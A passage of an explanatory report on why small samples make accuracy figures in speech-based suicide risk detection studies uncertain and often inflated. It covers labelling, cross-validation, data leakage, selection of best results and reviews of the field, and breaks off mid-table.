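# Small samples in speech-based suicide risk studies and the accuracy figures they report

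## How a speech study of suicide risk is built and scored

In speech-based suicide risk detection, researchers use computer models to assess from the sound of a person's voice whether that person is at risk of suicide. Speaking involves more than 100 muscles and several regions of the brain, according to Ng, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development*, and a disturbance in any of them can become audible. In 1921 the psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described depressed voices as lower, quieter, slower and more monotonous than others. Researchers want to use the voice because clinicians who assess suicide risk depend on what people choose to tell them. Min, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Acoustic Analysis of Speech for Screening for Suicide Risk*, cite a literature review in which about half of patients had denied suicidal thoughts in the week or month before they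 died by suicide.

*Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (Marie, Machart and colleagues, 2025) covers 33 studies from 2000 to 2024. Most drew on few people, usually at one site, so it is unclear how well their accuracy figures would hold for anyone else. Judging that requires knowing how such a study works, which this section explains mostly through an invented example with 60 participants.

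### Who takes part and what the label means

Suppose a team at a university clinic recruits 60 people. The team interviews each person, then places 20 in an at-risk group and 40 in a comparison group. The model's only task is to predict from each person's voice which group the team chose.

The accuracy a study reports depends heavily on who is in the comparison group. For *A Smartphone-Based Acoustic Machine Learning Pipeline for Detecting Suicidal Ideation*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) screened 715 students by questionnaire, confirmed suicidal thoughts in 48 of them by interview, and compared these with 48 chosen at random from students whose questionnaires showed little sign of risk. For *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers*, Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer (2022) compared helpline calls at imminent risk with calls at low risk and left out those at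 moderate risk. Both designs exclude the doubtful cases in the middle, which helpline counsellors also have to deal with.

To assign the label, many teams use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, an interview with set questions about the severity and intensity of suicidal thoughts and about any suicidal behaviour. Its severity section has five levels, from a wish to be dead to suicidal thoughts with intent and a plan. The scale covers past thoughts and behaviour. *Toward integrating clinical and non-clinical associates of suicidality*, a study of young people in Nairobi, used it to measure thoughts over the past month, behaviour over the past three months, and both over a lifetime. The Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation is a 19-item questionnaire that people fill in themselves. It has no universal cut-off; Min and colleagues counted a total of 15 or more as high risk, in line with earlier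 Korean research.

Other studies label risk differently. *Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection Using Whisper and Large Language Models* (2024) used a structured psychiatric interview for children and adolescents, which classified 631 of 1,179 participants as at risk. Belouali, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans*, used a single item from a depression questionnaire and counted any answer other than "not at all" as indicating risk. Marie and colleagues accepted current thoughts, past attempts, scale scores and clinical judgement as definitions of risk. The at-risk groups in two papers may therefore be quite different.

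These labels all describe the present or the past. Hardly any studies tracked what happened to their participants afterwards. Lyu and colleagues mention one exception, by Krautz and colleagues, which analysed recordings of people who had died by suicide and reached 76% accuracy. Present suicidal thoughts are a poor predictor of later suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and assessed suicidal thoughts as a test for later suicide. It found that 41% of the people who later died by suicide had expressed such thoughts at the earlier assessment, while 86% of those who did not die by suicide had expressed none. In the 29 studies that followed a group over time, for nine years on average, 1.7% of the people with suicidal thoughts died by suicide. These figures are rough because results varied considerably between studies.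 Still, even a model that reproduced an interview label perfectly would have all the label's limits.

Voice analysis is appealing partly because people conceal suicidal thoughts, but the models are trained on labels that depend on people disclosing them. Lyu and colleagues excluded students who scored high on a questionnaire's concealment items. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes some of the people whom such a tool is most needed to find.

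### From sound to numbers

Each of the 60 participants now reads ten sentences aloud, which gives 600 recordings of about five seconds each. Real studies collect speech in different ways. Min and colleagues recorded patients in conversation with a research nurse, always in the same room. Lyu and colleagues had students read 16 sentences into their own phones, and Belouali and colleagues had veterans answer open questions on a tablet at home.

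Software cuts every recording into speech frames, which are typically a few tens of milliseconds long because a voice stays steady enough to measure for only about that time. If the frames are 40 milliseconds long and overlap by half, a new one starts every 20 milliseconds, so a five-second sentence yields about 250 frames and the whole study about 150,000. For each frame, the software measures properties such as pitch, loudness and the spread of energy over frequencies.

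Most teams then summarise the frames of a recording, and the resulting numbers are the acoustic features. Belouali and colleagues took the mean, maximum, minimum, median and standard deviation of many of their frame measurements. Lyu and colleagues combined 30 measurements with 19 such summaries, giving 570 features for each sentence. There are usually far more features than a small study can use, so the team selects a subset. Lyu and colleagues kept 16 in each round of training, and Iyer and colleagues reduced theirs from 36 to 11.

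In training, a learning program receives the features with the correct labels and adjusts its internal settings to match those labels as closely as it can. The finished model gives each new voice a score, say between 0 and 1, and the team flags scores above a threshold it sets. The analysis pipeline is the full series of choices, from how to clean the sound to which type of model to use, and it can greatly affect accuracy. In *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, the best model using a basic set of features was right 49% of the time, and the best using a much larger set was right 75% of the time.

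### Three ways to count the sample

The invented study now has three possible sample sizes: 60 people, 600 recordings and about 150,000 frames. A paper may give any of these as its "n", but they are not interchangeable. All 2,500 frames from one woman have the same voice, room and label, so a researcher learns very little about other at-risk people from the last thousand.

One of the highest accuracies in the field is calculated per speech frame. Iyer and colleagues classified 469,332 of 470,032 frames correctly, or 99.85%. The frames came from 281 callers, and all 700 errors came from one of them. Calculated per caller, the accuracy is 280 out of 281. This is almost as high, but it is based on a sample of 281, and each caller counts equally no matter how long they spoke.

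Min and colleagues had 348 recordings from 104 patients, and Belouali and colleagues had 588 from 124 veterans. Scoring each recording separately is reasonable in studies like these, which return to the same people over months, because a person's label can change. Twenty-six of the veterans moved between suicidal and non-suicidal answers during the study. But the 588 recordings still came from only 124 different voices. Lyu and colleagues took the stricter approach of averaging each student's 16 sets of features into one and scoring 96 people.

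### Turning predictions into a score

Suppose the invented team also scores people, and the model's flags fall as follows. Researchers call such a table a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk group | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Comparison group | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 22 | 38 | 60 |

Accuracy is the share of all 60 people the model classified correctly, which is (14 + 32) / 60, or 77%. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk people it flagged, 14 of 20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of comparison people it did not flag, 32 of 40, or 80%.

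A rule that ignores the recordings and labels everyone not at risk is right about 40 of the 60 people, or 67%. The model, at 77%, is right about six more people than this rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The rule's balanced accuracy is (0% + 100%) / 2, or 50%, which is no better than chance, while the model's is 75%.

The more uneven the groups, the more this matters. Of the 588 recordings from veterans, 504 were non-suicidal, so a constant answer of "not suicidal" would score 86%. The best model that Belouali and colleagues built had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 70%, which works out at roughly 72% accuracy on the same mix. By plain accuracy it loses to a rule that would never find anybody. In a study with equal groups the problem disappears. The main model of Lyu and colleagues found 35 of 48 students with suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged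 10 of the 48 others, so it was right about 73 of 96 people, or 76%, against 50% for a constant answer. (Their table of results gives a slightly lower accuracy, 74.8%.)

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in fact at risk. In the invented study it is 14 of 22, or 64%. But a third of these participants were at risk because the team recruited them that way. Among 1,000 people of whom 50 are at risk, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 35 correct flags and 190 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 16%. Lyu and colleagues warn against reading accuracy in a balanced sample as positive predictive value.

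All the measures so far depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more at-risk people but also wrongly flags more of the others. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen at-risk person scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison person. With groups of 20 and 40 there are 800 possible pairs, and if the at-risk person scores higher in 640 of them, the AUC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because each pair has one person from each group, the relative size of the groups does not inflate the AUC. It can also give a less favorable picture than accuracy. Min and colleagues' model for telling high-risk patients from other patients had an accuracy of 69% and an AUC of 0.62.

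### Testing on people the model has not met

These numbers mean little if the model is tested on the same people it was trained on. Given enough features, a model can classify 60 such people almost perfectly by relying on chance patterns, such as a few at-risk participants happening to have colds. This is called overfitting, and the patterns will not recur in new people. The obvious remedy is to keep some participants out of training and test the model on them, but a team with 60 participants can spare only a few.

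Cross-validation is the usual compromise. In five-fold cross-validation, the team divides the participants into five groups of 12, trains on 48 people, tests on the remaining 12, and repeats this until each group has been tested once. The general name is k-fold cross-validation, where k is the number of groups. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, in which the team trains on 59 people and tests on the remaining one, 60 times. Either way, the team gets a prediction for every participant from a model that did not train on that participant. It also builds five or 60 slightly different models, so the reported figure describes the training procedure more than any single model.

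That holds only under a participant-level split, which keeps all ten of a person's sentences on the same side. Under a recording-level split, the same person can appear in both the training and test data, and the model may score well by recognising voices. Iyer et al., Belouali et al. and Lyu et al. all split by participant.

Data leakage, in which information about the test participants reaches the model, can also occur through choices made before the test. If the team picks its 16 best features using all 60 people and then cross-validates, the test participants have already influenced the model. Nested cross-validation prevents this by splitting the 48 training people again and choosing features and settings on those inner splits alone. The team then tests the model on the 12 people it held back. Belouali and colleagues tuned their models this way, with five outer and five inner parts.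 The review by Marie and colleagues included 29 studies that trained a classifier, of which 16 used k-fold and 11 used leave-one-out cross-validation, with some overlap, and one used the nested form. Even in a careful design, test results can influence which model a study highlights. Lyu and colleagues confined feature selection and tuning to the training folds, then compared seven finished models on the same test folds. The AUC ranged from 0.629 to 0.813, and their conclusion reports the highest figure.

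Even strict cross-validation is internal validation, because it tests a model on the sample used to build it. Ng and colleagues point out that training and test data from one dataset usually share hardware and background noise, so the test cannot show whether the model would work elsewhere. Temporal validation uses data that the team collects later at the same site, from the same or different people. External validation tests the unchanged model on different people at another place, service or study. Papers do not always use the terms this way. Min and colleagues call their test on later visits "external", but it was temporal because the patients and the hospital were the same. *A Feasibility Study Using a Machine Learning Suicide Risk Prediction Model* better fits the definition of external validation. Its models were trained on speech samples from two other studies and tested on 267 interviews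 with 60 school students, and the best reached an AUC of 0.78. However, those models analyzed the students' words, not the sound of their voices.

The studies that Marie and colleagues reviewed report accuracies from 54%, for acoustic features alone in one study, to 100%. Some of that spread must come from differences in the task, since telling suicidal patients from depressed ones is harder than telling imminent-risk callers from low-risk ones. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from the number of people in each study and how the researchers tested the model.

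## Why few participants make accuracy uncertain and often too high

The accuracy measured in a small study depends partly on chance, and another 60 participants from the same clinic would have given a somewhat higher or lower figure. The reported figure is often too high because research teams try several models and sets of features and tend to report whichever did best. The more the figures vary by chance, the further the best one is likely to be above the true accuracy.

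### How far chance can move a figure

The invented team from the previous section classified 46 of 60 people correctly, or 77%. What it would like to know is the true accuracy, meaning the share its model would get right among everyone the clinic might have recruited in the same way. A confidence interval is a range of true values that fit the observed one reasonably well. Statisticians construct a 95% interval so that, over many repeated studies, about 95% of the intervals contain the true value. For a share such as accuracy, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of people tested and z is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

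(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For an observed accuracy of 80%, this gives:

| People tested | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 67 | 69% to 88% |
| 200 | 74% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

The studies that Marie and colleagues reviewed had between 16 and 1,179 participants, with a median of 67. In a study of that median size, a reported accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 87%. The width of this range shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes about four times as many people.

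For the invented study, the interval for accuracy runs from 65% to 86%. It includes 67%, the accuracy of the rule that labels everyone not at risk. Sensitivity is even less certain because it depends only on the 20 people in the at-risk group. The model flagged 14 of them, or 70%, and the interval for sensitivity runs from 48% to 85%.

Scherer, Pestian and Morency (2013), in *Investigating the speech characteristics of suicidal adolescents*, one of the smallest studies in the field, compared interviews with 16 suicidal and non-suicidal adolescents, using about a dozen acoustic features and a participant-level split. Marie and colleagues give an accuracy of 75% for a support vector machine, which separates two groups by the widest possible gap, and 81.25% for a hidden Markov model, which represents how the sound changes over time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning and Large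 Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis*, specify that the 81.25% refers to whole interviews. These percentages correspond to 12 and 13 of the 16 adolescents, so the hidden Markov model classified one more adolescent correctly than the support vector machine.

The interval for 13 out of 16 runs from 57% to 93%. Someone tossing a coin for each adolescent would get 13 or more right only about 1% of the time, so the result is decent evidence that the model did better than guessing, but very weak evidence of how much better. Scoring shorter pieces of speech does not solve this problem. Chen and colleagues report that the same model was 69% accurate on single utterances. There were many more utterances than interviews, but they came from the same 16 adolescents.

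The n in the formula is the number of people tested, which can be far smaller than the number in the study. Chen and colleagues had data from 1,284 callers to a Chinese helpline, a very large sample for this field, but compared their methods on a test set of 46 people. At that size, each misclassified person lowers accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, and the interval around an accuracy of 80% would run from 66% to 89%.

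Random variation does not explain every strikingly high accuracy figure. Iyer and colleagues' model classified 280 of 281 helpline callers correctly when results were counted per caller, with a confidence interval of 98.0% to 99.9%. If this figure overstates the model's accuracy for other callers, the reason must be something other than chance.

The AUC scatters too. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used approximation in 1982. Let A be the AUC, m the number of at-risk people and n the number of comparison people. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed AUC and the true one, is then

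√{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn}

Q₁ is the chance that two random at-risk people both score higher than a random comparison person, and Hanley and McNeil approximate it as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random at-risk person scores higher than two random comparison people, which is approximately 2A²/(1 + A). Both terms are needed because the pairs behind an AUC overlap. Two groups of 48 form 2,304 pairs, and each person appears in 48 of them, so one unusual voice affects many pairs.

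Lyu and colleagues had groups of this size, and their seven models had AUCs from 0.629 to 0.813. For an AUC of 0.73, near the middle of that range, the numerator is 6.08. Dividing by 2,304 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.05. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 0.63 to 0.83. In the invented study, with groups of 20 and 40 and an AUC of 0.80, the standard error is 0.066 and the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.93.

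### Why cross-validated figures scatter even more

The Wilson interval assumes that the model is fixed and that each tested person is independent of the others. Cross-validation meets neither condition exactly, because it trains a new model for each fold and the training sets overlap heavily. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the actual scatter of accuracy estimates using artificial data, for which the true accuracy can be known.

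Varoquaux's program drew data points from two overlapping groups, placed so that a support vector machine would be right about 75% of the time. It estimated the model's accuracy by cross-validation on a small sample, then tested the model on 10,000 new points to measure its real accuracy. Varoquaux repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size and recorded the difference between the two figures. The "actual" columns in the table below give the range that contained 90% of these differences. The "apparent" columns give the error bars a researcher would usually calculate, based on how much the results differ between folds.

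| Sample size | Leave-one-out: apparent | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 random splits: apparent | 50 random splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

As a rule of thumb, Varoquaux suggests errors of 15 percentage points either way for 30 samples, 10 for 100, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. If 100 predictions each had an independent 75% chance of being correct, the corresponding figure would be only 7 points. The Wilson intervals above are therefore best read as minimum estimates of the uncertainty.

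The "apparent" columns matter because many papers report an average over folds with a plus-or-minus figure. With 50 random splits of the same 100 samples, that figure would be 2 points when the real error is about 8 points. The splits reuse the same people, so their results vary far less than results from new people would. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of chemicals, adapted Varoquaux's simulation to the AUC and also found that the error bars around cross-validated averages are often too narrow.

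Most of the scatter comes from who happens to be in the sample, so a better method of cross-validation would not solve this. Varoquaux repeated the simulation with an ideal classifier that learned nothing from the sample, and the errors were much the same.

Studies of real patients show similar scatter. Varoquaux examined a public competition to recognise schizophrenia from brain scans, where the organisers scored every entry on one group of 30 people and again on another group of 28. The two scores for the same method commonly differed by as much as 15 points in either direction. In speech research, Marie and colleagues list the AUCs of the six acoustic models that Belouali and colleagues tested on 124 veterans, with standard deviations from 0.06 to 0.25. The model with the largest standard deviation, a support vector machine, had an average AUC of 0.63. If the standard deviations describe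 differences between folds, as they probably do, that model ranked veterans well in some folds and worse than chance in others.

### How picking the best result raises it

Suppose a team tests 50 models on 20 people, and every model guesses at random. Each model has about a 2.1% chance of classifying 15 or more people correctly, an accuracy of at least 75%. The chance that none of the 50 does so is 0.979^50, or about 35%. The team therefore has a 65% chance of finding at least one model with an accuracy of 75% or more, and a 95% chance of finding one with at least 70%. If the team tests the same models on 50 people, the chance that any of them reaches 75% falls below 1%, so trying many models is misleading mainly when the test is small.

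A team could plausibly try fifty analysis pipelines. Of the 29 studies with a classifier in the review by Marie and colleagues, 16 tested a single type of model and none tested more than six. But a team also chooses which acoustic features to use, how to clean the sound, and whether to analyse reading or conversation. Six types of model, three sets of features and three ways of cleaning the sound make 54 pipelines. Researchers make some of these choices informally, when they try something else after a disappointing result, and never report them in the paper.

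Real pipelines work on the same recordings and make many of the same mistakes, so 50 of them offer fewer than 50 separate chances of a lucky score. An experiment in Varoquaux's paper shows how high the best score can still be. It used brain scans of one person looking at faces and places, with the labels swapped in every second session so that they could not be predicted from the scans and the expected accuracy was 50%. Varoquaux ran almost 50 standard pipelines on these data. On all 12 sessions, they scored between 44% and 52%. The best score rose to 57% on six sessions and 71% on four. Varoquaux notes that shifts in the person's attention may have contributed, along with chance. Either way, a researcher with only those four sessions could have published an accuracy of 71% when the expected accuracy was 50%.

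*Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar result from research on depression, in which researchers ran 48 pipelines on brain scans, using randomly drawn test sets of different sizes. Accuracies ranged from 51% to 79% with 100 people in the test set, and from 35% to 95% with 20.

Researchers can also select the best result after a careful test, as Lyu and colleagues did when they put the highest of their seven AUCs, 0.813, in their conclusion. If the seven models were equally good and their errors independent, the highest AUC would on average be 1.35 standard errors, or about 0.07, above the true value. The real inflation is probably smaller because all seven were scored on the same 96 students. Some of the models may also really be better than others, since the gap between the best and worst was 0.18, somewhat wider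 than the 0.14 that chance alone would typically produce among seven independent results. The 0.813 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, but only testing new participants could show by how much.

Journals and researchers add another round of selection when they leave weak results unpublished. Suppose many teams have models with a true accuracy of 70%, and each team publishes only if it observes at least 80%. With 20 people per study, about 24% of the teams would publish, and their average reported accuracy would be 83%. A reader of those studies would overestimate the accuracy by 13 points, even though no team made an error or tried more than one model. With 200 people per study, only about one team in a thousand would observe 80% or more. Berisha and colleagues suggest that selective publication, together with the scatter in small samples, could explain why smaller studies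 report higher accuracies in several fields.

### Why many features and few people invite overfitting

Berisha and colleagues write that clinical speech models typically start from hundreds or thousands of features, while the databases often contain tens or hundreds of patients with a few minutes of speech each. Statisticians call the resulting problem the curse of dimensionality, where each feature counts as one dimension.

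If a team records only whether each feature is high or low, every added feature doubles the number of possible combinations. Two features allow four combinations, such as high pitch with low loudness, while ten allow 1,024 and 16 allow 65,536. Sixty participants can fill at most 60 combinations. Berisha and colleagues call the empty regions blind spots. Two models can make the same predictions for every participant in a study but different predictions for most people who fall in a blind spot, and no test on the original data can show which model is right. Some blind spots are harmless because no real voice has that combination of features. Others are empty only because the study was small or recruited everyone at one clinic.

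Extra features also make it easier to fit the training data by accident. A simple model might multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag everyone above a threshold. With 59 features, such a model can separate 60 people perfectly into any two groups, even groups chosen at random, as long as the features have no exact linear relationship. A perfect fit to the training data is then no evidence that the voices carry information about risk.

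Flexible models can do much the same with few features. In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) generated 10 data points with two features, randomly assigned them to two groups, and trained a flexible support vector machine to classify them. Over 1,000 repetitions, the model classified two test points correctly about 81% of the time when its training data included them, and 50% of the time when it was trained only on the other eight.

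Unstable voice measurements make the problem worse. Berisha and colleagues cite research in which most of the speech features common in clinical studies varied considerably from day to day, even though the speakers' health, the device and the surroundings stayed the same. When a feature depends partly on the day of the recording, two small groups are more likely to differ by chance.

How many people a model needs depends on how complicated it is. According to Berisha and colleagues, the number grows only linearly for weighted-sum models under ideal sampling, so twice as many features require about twice as many people. It can grow much faster for more flexible models. Biased recruitment also leaves gaps in the data that adding more people from the same source will not fill.

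Overfitting makes the reported accuracy too high when data from the test participants was also used to develop the model, because the chance patterns it learned then come partly from the people it is tested on. If their data was kept out of development, a model that has learned chance patterns will do badly on them, and the test will reveal the overfitting.

### How choosing features too early manufactures accuracy

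This can happen to a team that believes it has kept its training and test data apart. Suppose the invented team extracts 570 features from each of its 60 participants, and suppose that none of the features has anything to do with suicide risk. The team then takes these steps:

1. It compares the at-risk group of 20 with the comparison group of 40 on every feature. Purely by chance, about 28 of the 570 differ enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance.
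2. It keeps the 16 features with the largest differences. On these, the groups will typically differ by about 0.7 standard deviations, which would be a sizeable effect if it were real.
3. It divides the participants into five groups of 12 for cross-validation and trains a model on 48 people. The model picks up the direction of each difference, for instance that at-risk people score higher on feature 212.
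4. It tests the model on the remaining 12 people, and most of the predictions are correct.

The fourth step succeeds because of the first. The team chose feature 212 because at-risk people scored higher on it among all 60 participants, including the 12 it is now testing. If the at-risk people among those 12 had scored lower on it, the team would probably have chosen a different feature. Each of the 16 features is a weak clue, but if they are independent, adding them up would classify about 90% of these participants correctly. The same model would be right half of the time on new people. Real acoustic features overlap a good deal, so the effect would be smaller, but it would have the same cause.

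Researchers can avoid this problem by carrying out the first two steps inside each training part, as in nested cross-validation. The list of features may then differ from fold to fold. The chosen features will still show large differences among the 48 training people, but no consistent difference among the 12 test people, whose data were not used to choose them. Vabalas and colleagues tested this with random data on 50 artificial participants. When they chose 10 features using everyone, the groups differed strongly even within the fifth of the data reserved for testing. When they chose the features without that fifth, the groups differed in it only about as much as chance would predict.

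In their main simulations, Vabalas and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy using datasets of 20 to 1,000 artificial participants, half in each group. The 50 features were pure noise, so an unbiased test should average 50% accuracy. They ran each of two analyses 50 times per sample size. One used a support vector machine with an elaborate feature selection method, and the other used logistic regression, a simpler model, with the kind of selection described above.

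When the researchers chose features and settings on the whole dataset and cross-validated afterwards, average accuracy was well above 50%. The excess was largest in the smallest samples and still present at 1,000 participants. With nested cross-validation, or a separate test group set aside at the start, accuracy did not differ significantly from 50% at 96.5% of the sample sizes. When they chose the settings inside the training folds but still chose features on the whole dataset, accuracy was too high at every sample size. When they did the reverse, the support vector machine was significantly above 50% at 56% of the sample sizes and logistic regression at 2%, and average accuracy was much closer to 50%. Choosing features on the whole dataset therefore caused most of the inflation, at least for these models, which cut 50 features down substantially. In further runs with 100 participants,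 the inflation grew as the number of features rose from 20 to 200.

These results also contradict an earlier conclusion about small samples. Combrisson and Jerbi had found that models trained on random data exceeded 50% accuracy more often in small samples, and had concluded that small samples are a poor approximation of true randomness. Vabalas and colleagues found no such excess when they kept training and test data fully apart, even with 20 participants. Small samples make unbiased accuracy estimates vary widely around the correct average, but the average itself shifts only when there is some form of selection or leakage.

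Vabalas and colleagues call their faulty procedure "K-fold CV", but k-fold cross-validation is sound if the team makes its choices inside the training folds. A reader therefore learns little from the label. The 28 classifier studies in the review by Marie and colleagues that did not use nested cross-validation did not necessarily report inflated figures. A team that fixes its features and settings in advance does not need nesting, and a team may choose its features inside each fold without calling the procedure nested. But when a team reports choosing a few features out of hundreds and does not state which participants it used to choose them, a reader cannot rule out that the selection produced much of the accuracy.

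### How a small study can also understate what is possible

Small samples can also lower accuracy. A model trained on few people learns less, so in a clean test it should be less accurate than the same model trained on more people. According to Ng and colleagues, accuracy should rise steadily with sample size, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Vabalas and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a real signal to their artificial data. They shifted 10 of the 50 features by half a standard deviation in one group and left the rest as noise. The best possible classifier would be right about 79% of the time on such data. Under nested cross-validation, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with around 700 participants. The faulty procedure gave higher figures at every sample size, and with fewer than 60 participants it often gave 100%. In small samples, it inflated accuracy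 by more than the shortage of training data reduced it.

A rough calculation for the same data shows how large that disadvantage can be. A simple model that compares each new person with the average of each group should be right about 67% of the time after training on 40 people, 72% after 100, and 77% after 700. Cross-validation lowers the result slightly further, because each model trains on only part of the sample, such as 48 people out of 60.

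A modest accuracy figure from a careful small study therefore doesn't prove that the voice contains little information about suicide risk. Marie and colleagues suggest that small samples may be why only one of the studies they reviewed used deep neural networks, which have very many adjustable settings. A larger study might reach higher accuracy with the same kind of recordings. But that possibility doesn't make a high figure from a small study more believable, because luck in testing can raise the figure by about as much as having few participants to learn from lowers it. With 40 participants, the simple model above would average 12 points below the best possible accuracy, yet a single test could still come out above 80% by luck.

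## What surveys of published studies show about sample size and accuracy

If small samples inflate accuracy in the ways just described, larger studies should report lower accuracy, even though a model trained on more people should normally do better. Researchers have found that larger speech studies of dementia do report lower accuracy. Suicide studies are too few and too different from one another to show whether the same is true of them. They also include fewer people than the number of papers suggests.

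### How many people the suicide studies rest on

Of the 33 studies that Marie and colleagues reviewed, at least 25 were single-centre studies, and 13 came from Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. An earlier review, *Detection of Suicide Risk Using Vocal Characteristics* (Iyer and Meyer, 2022), covers 21 studies up to 2021, many of them the same ones. The sample sizes it lists range from 3 to 381, with a median of 60. Iyer and Meyer count 17 of the samples as small, and eight studies had comparison groups of fewer than 10 people.

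These papers do not all describe different people. Iyer and Meyer traced where the research teams got their recordings, and five papers turn out to have used the same two databases. One database holds interviews with people who had answered an advertisement for low-cost psychotherapy. The other holds recordings of patients who attempted or died by suicide within hours to weeks. The five papers are *Acoustical properties of speech as indicators of depression and suicidal risk* (France, Shiavi and colleagues, 2000), *Investigation of vocal jitter and glottal flow spectrum* (Ozdas, Shiavi and colleagues, 2004), two more papers by Ozdas's team, and one by Subari and colleagues from 2010. A sixth paper used only the psychotherapy interviews. Four others used recordings from the emergency department of Vanderbilt's hospital, and four more used interviews from Cincinnati Children's Hospital. Together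 these sources account for 14 of the 21 papers. (Iyer and Meyer's abstract attributes 15 papers to the first two databases alone, but it seems to count papers that used both of them twice.)

All five papers that share the two databases are also among the 33 that Marie and colleagues reviewed. Three of them had 30 participants each, and most of these were probably the same people. If those people were unusually easy to classify, all three papers would report high accuracy, and a reader would mistake the effect of one lucky sample for three separate successes.

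Newer papers overlap as well. *Exploring gender-specific speech patterns in automatic suicide risk assessment* (Gerczuk, Amiriparian and colleagues, 2024) and *Non-invasive suicide risk prediction through speech analysis* (Amiriparian, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2024) each analysed 20 patients. They share nearly all their authors, so they very likely used the same recordings. Using speech alone, one paper reports a balanced accuracy of 66%, and the other, which used separate models for women and men, reports 81%. The 15-point gap comes from the analysis, but a reader who sees both results in a list of studies could attribute it to different samples.

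Two reviews report different numbers of participants for some of the same studies. Marie and colleagues list 67 participants for the study by France and colleagues, while Iyer and Meyer list 115. For the study of suicidal adolescents by Scherer and colleagues, they list 16 and 60, respectively. One review may have counted only the people whose voices the model classified, and the other everyone in the database. A plot of accuracy against sample size would therefore look different depending on which review the numbers came from.

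### A hopeful review and its medians

Iyer and Meyer consider the accuracies promising and recommend building voice analysis into telehealth services, particularly suicide helplines. In their abstract, they support this with a median accuracy of 95% for the timing of speech, which includes the length of pauses, and 90.3% for the spread of energy over frequencies.

The body of the paper gives lower medians for the same two groups of measurements, 85.5% and 81.5%. The 90.3% figure also appears there, but as the result of a single study with 20 participants. The median for timing comes from only three studies, with accuracies between 66% and 100%. Judging by their titles, one was about predicting depression scores and another about psychological distress in general. The median of three such results is a weak estimate of how well speech timing reveals suicide risk.

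Iyer and Meyer also compared types of model. Quadratic discriminant analysis had the highest median accuracy, 85.4%, compared with 75.9% for support vector machines. It is an old statistical method that describes each group by an average and a spread, then assigns a new voice to the group it fits better. Iyer and Meyer take this result as a sign that simpler methods may work better for this task.

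Sample size could explain the same gap. Among the studies that used quadratic discriminant analysis, Iyer and Meyer list sizes for six, with a median of about 29 participants. The median for the four studies that used support vector machines is 92. Researchers had therefore mostly tried the method with the higher accuracy on very small groups, where luck and selection raise the best result the most. The studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is right, but it gives no good reason to prefer quadratic discriminant analysis, the older method.

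The same review rated none of its 21 studies as having a low risk of bias. It reports nine at moderate risk and 12 at high risk, but it cites 14 studies for the first group and seven for the second. The main problems were confounders, how researchers selected participants, and selective reporting of results.

These ratings are of little use for judging overfitting, because Iyer and Meyer used a tool designed for non-randomised studies of treatments. Marie and colleagues used PROBAST, which is meant for prediction models. It has 20 questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. For the analysis questions, a reviewer has to judge whether enough participants had the outcome and whether the researchers allowed for overfitting.

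*Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* gathered PROBAST ratings from 139 reviews covering thousands of studies in many fields. High risk of bias was common, especially in the analysis, and had changed little over time, so a poor rating does not set suicide research apart from other prediction research. Agreement between raters was low, so another pair of reviewers might well have rated a given study differently.

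### Whether accuracy falls with sample size in suicide studies

The table below lists ten studies in order of sample size. Two of the larger ones have not been mentioned earlier in this report. *Read speech voice quality and disfluency* (Stasak, Epps and colleagues, 2021) had 246 participants. *A machine learning approach to identifying the thought markers of suicidal subjects* (Pestian, Sorter and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial at several centres with 379 participants. The results are for models that used only the sound of speech, except in the last row, where the model also used the words.

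| Study | People | Groups compared | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer and colleagues | 16 | Suicidal and non-suicidal adolescents | Leave-one-out | 75% to 81% |
| Gerczuk and colleagues | 20 | Patients at high and low risk | Leave-one-out | 81% balanced accuracy |
| Ozdas and colleagues | 30 | High-risk, depressed and healthy men | Leave-one-out | 75% against depressed men, 85% against healthy men |
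| France and colleagues | 67 | High-risk, depressed and control participants | Leave-one-out | 71% to 75% |
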